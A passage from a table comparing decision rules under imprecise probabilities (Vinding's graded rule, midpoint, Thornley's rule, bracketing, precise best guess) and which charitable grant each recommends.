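| Vinding's graded rule | The programme, to degree 0.14 | Neither grant leads everywhere. In the second table the programme would be fully better than the project. Counting a large shared background could reverse the ranking. |
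| Midpoint of the leads | The programme, to degree 0.14 | Effects that are equal for both grants cancel out, however large they are. |
| Thornley's rule | The programme or the project, but not doing nothing | Each grant does well when the other does badly. In the second table, doing nothing would be permissible and the project would not. |
| Bracketing | Bed nets, unless one of the grants clearly does more for people alive now | Nobody can assess the balance of effects on later people. If the grants shared those effects, the top-down version could still rank the programme above the project. |
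| Precise best guess | The programme with equal weights, the project with half the weight on *p*₁ | Effects that are equal for both grants cancel out, whatever the weights. |
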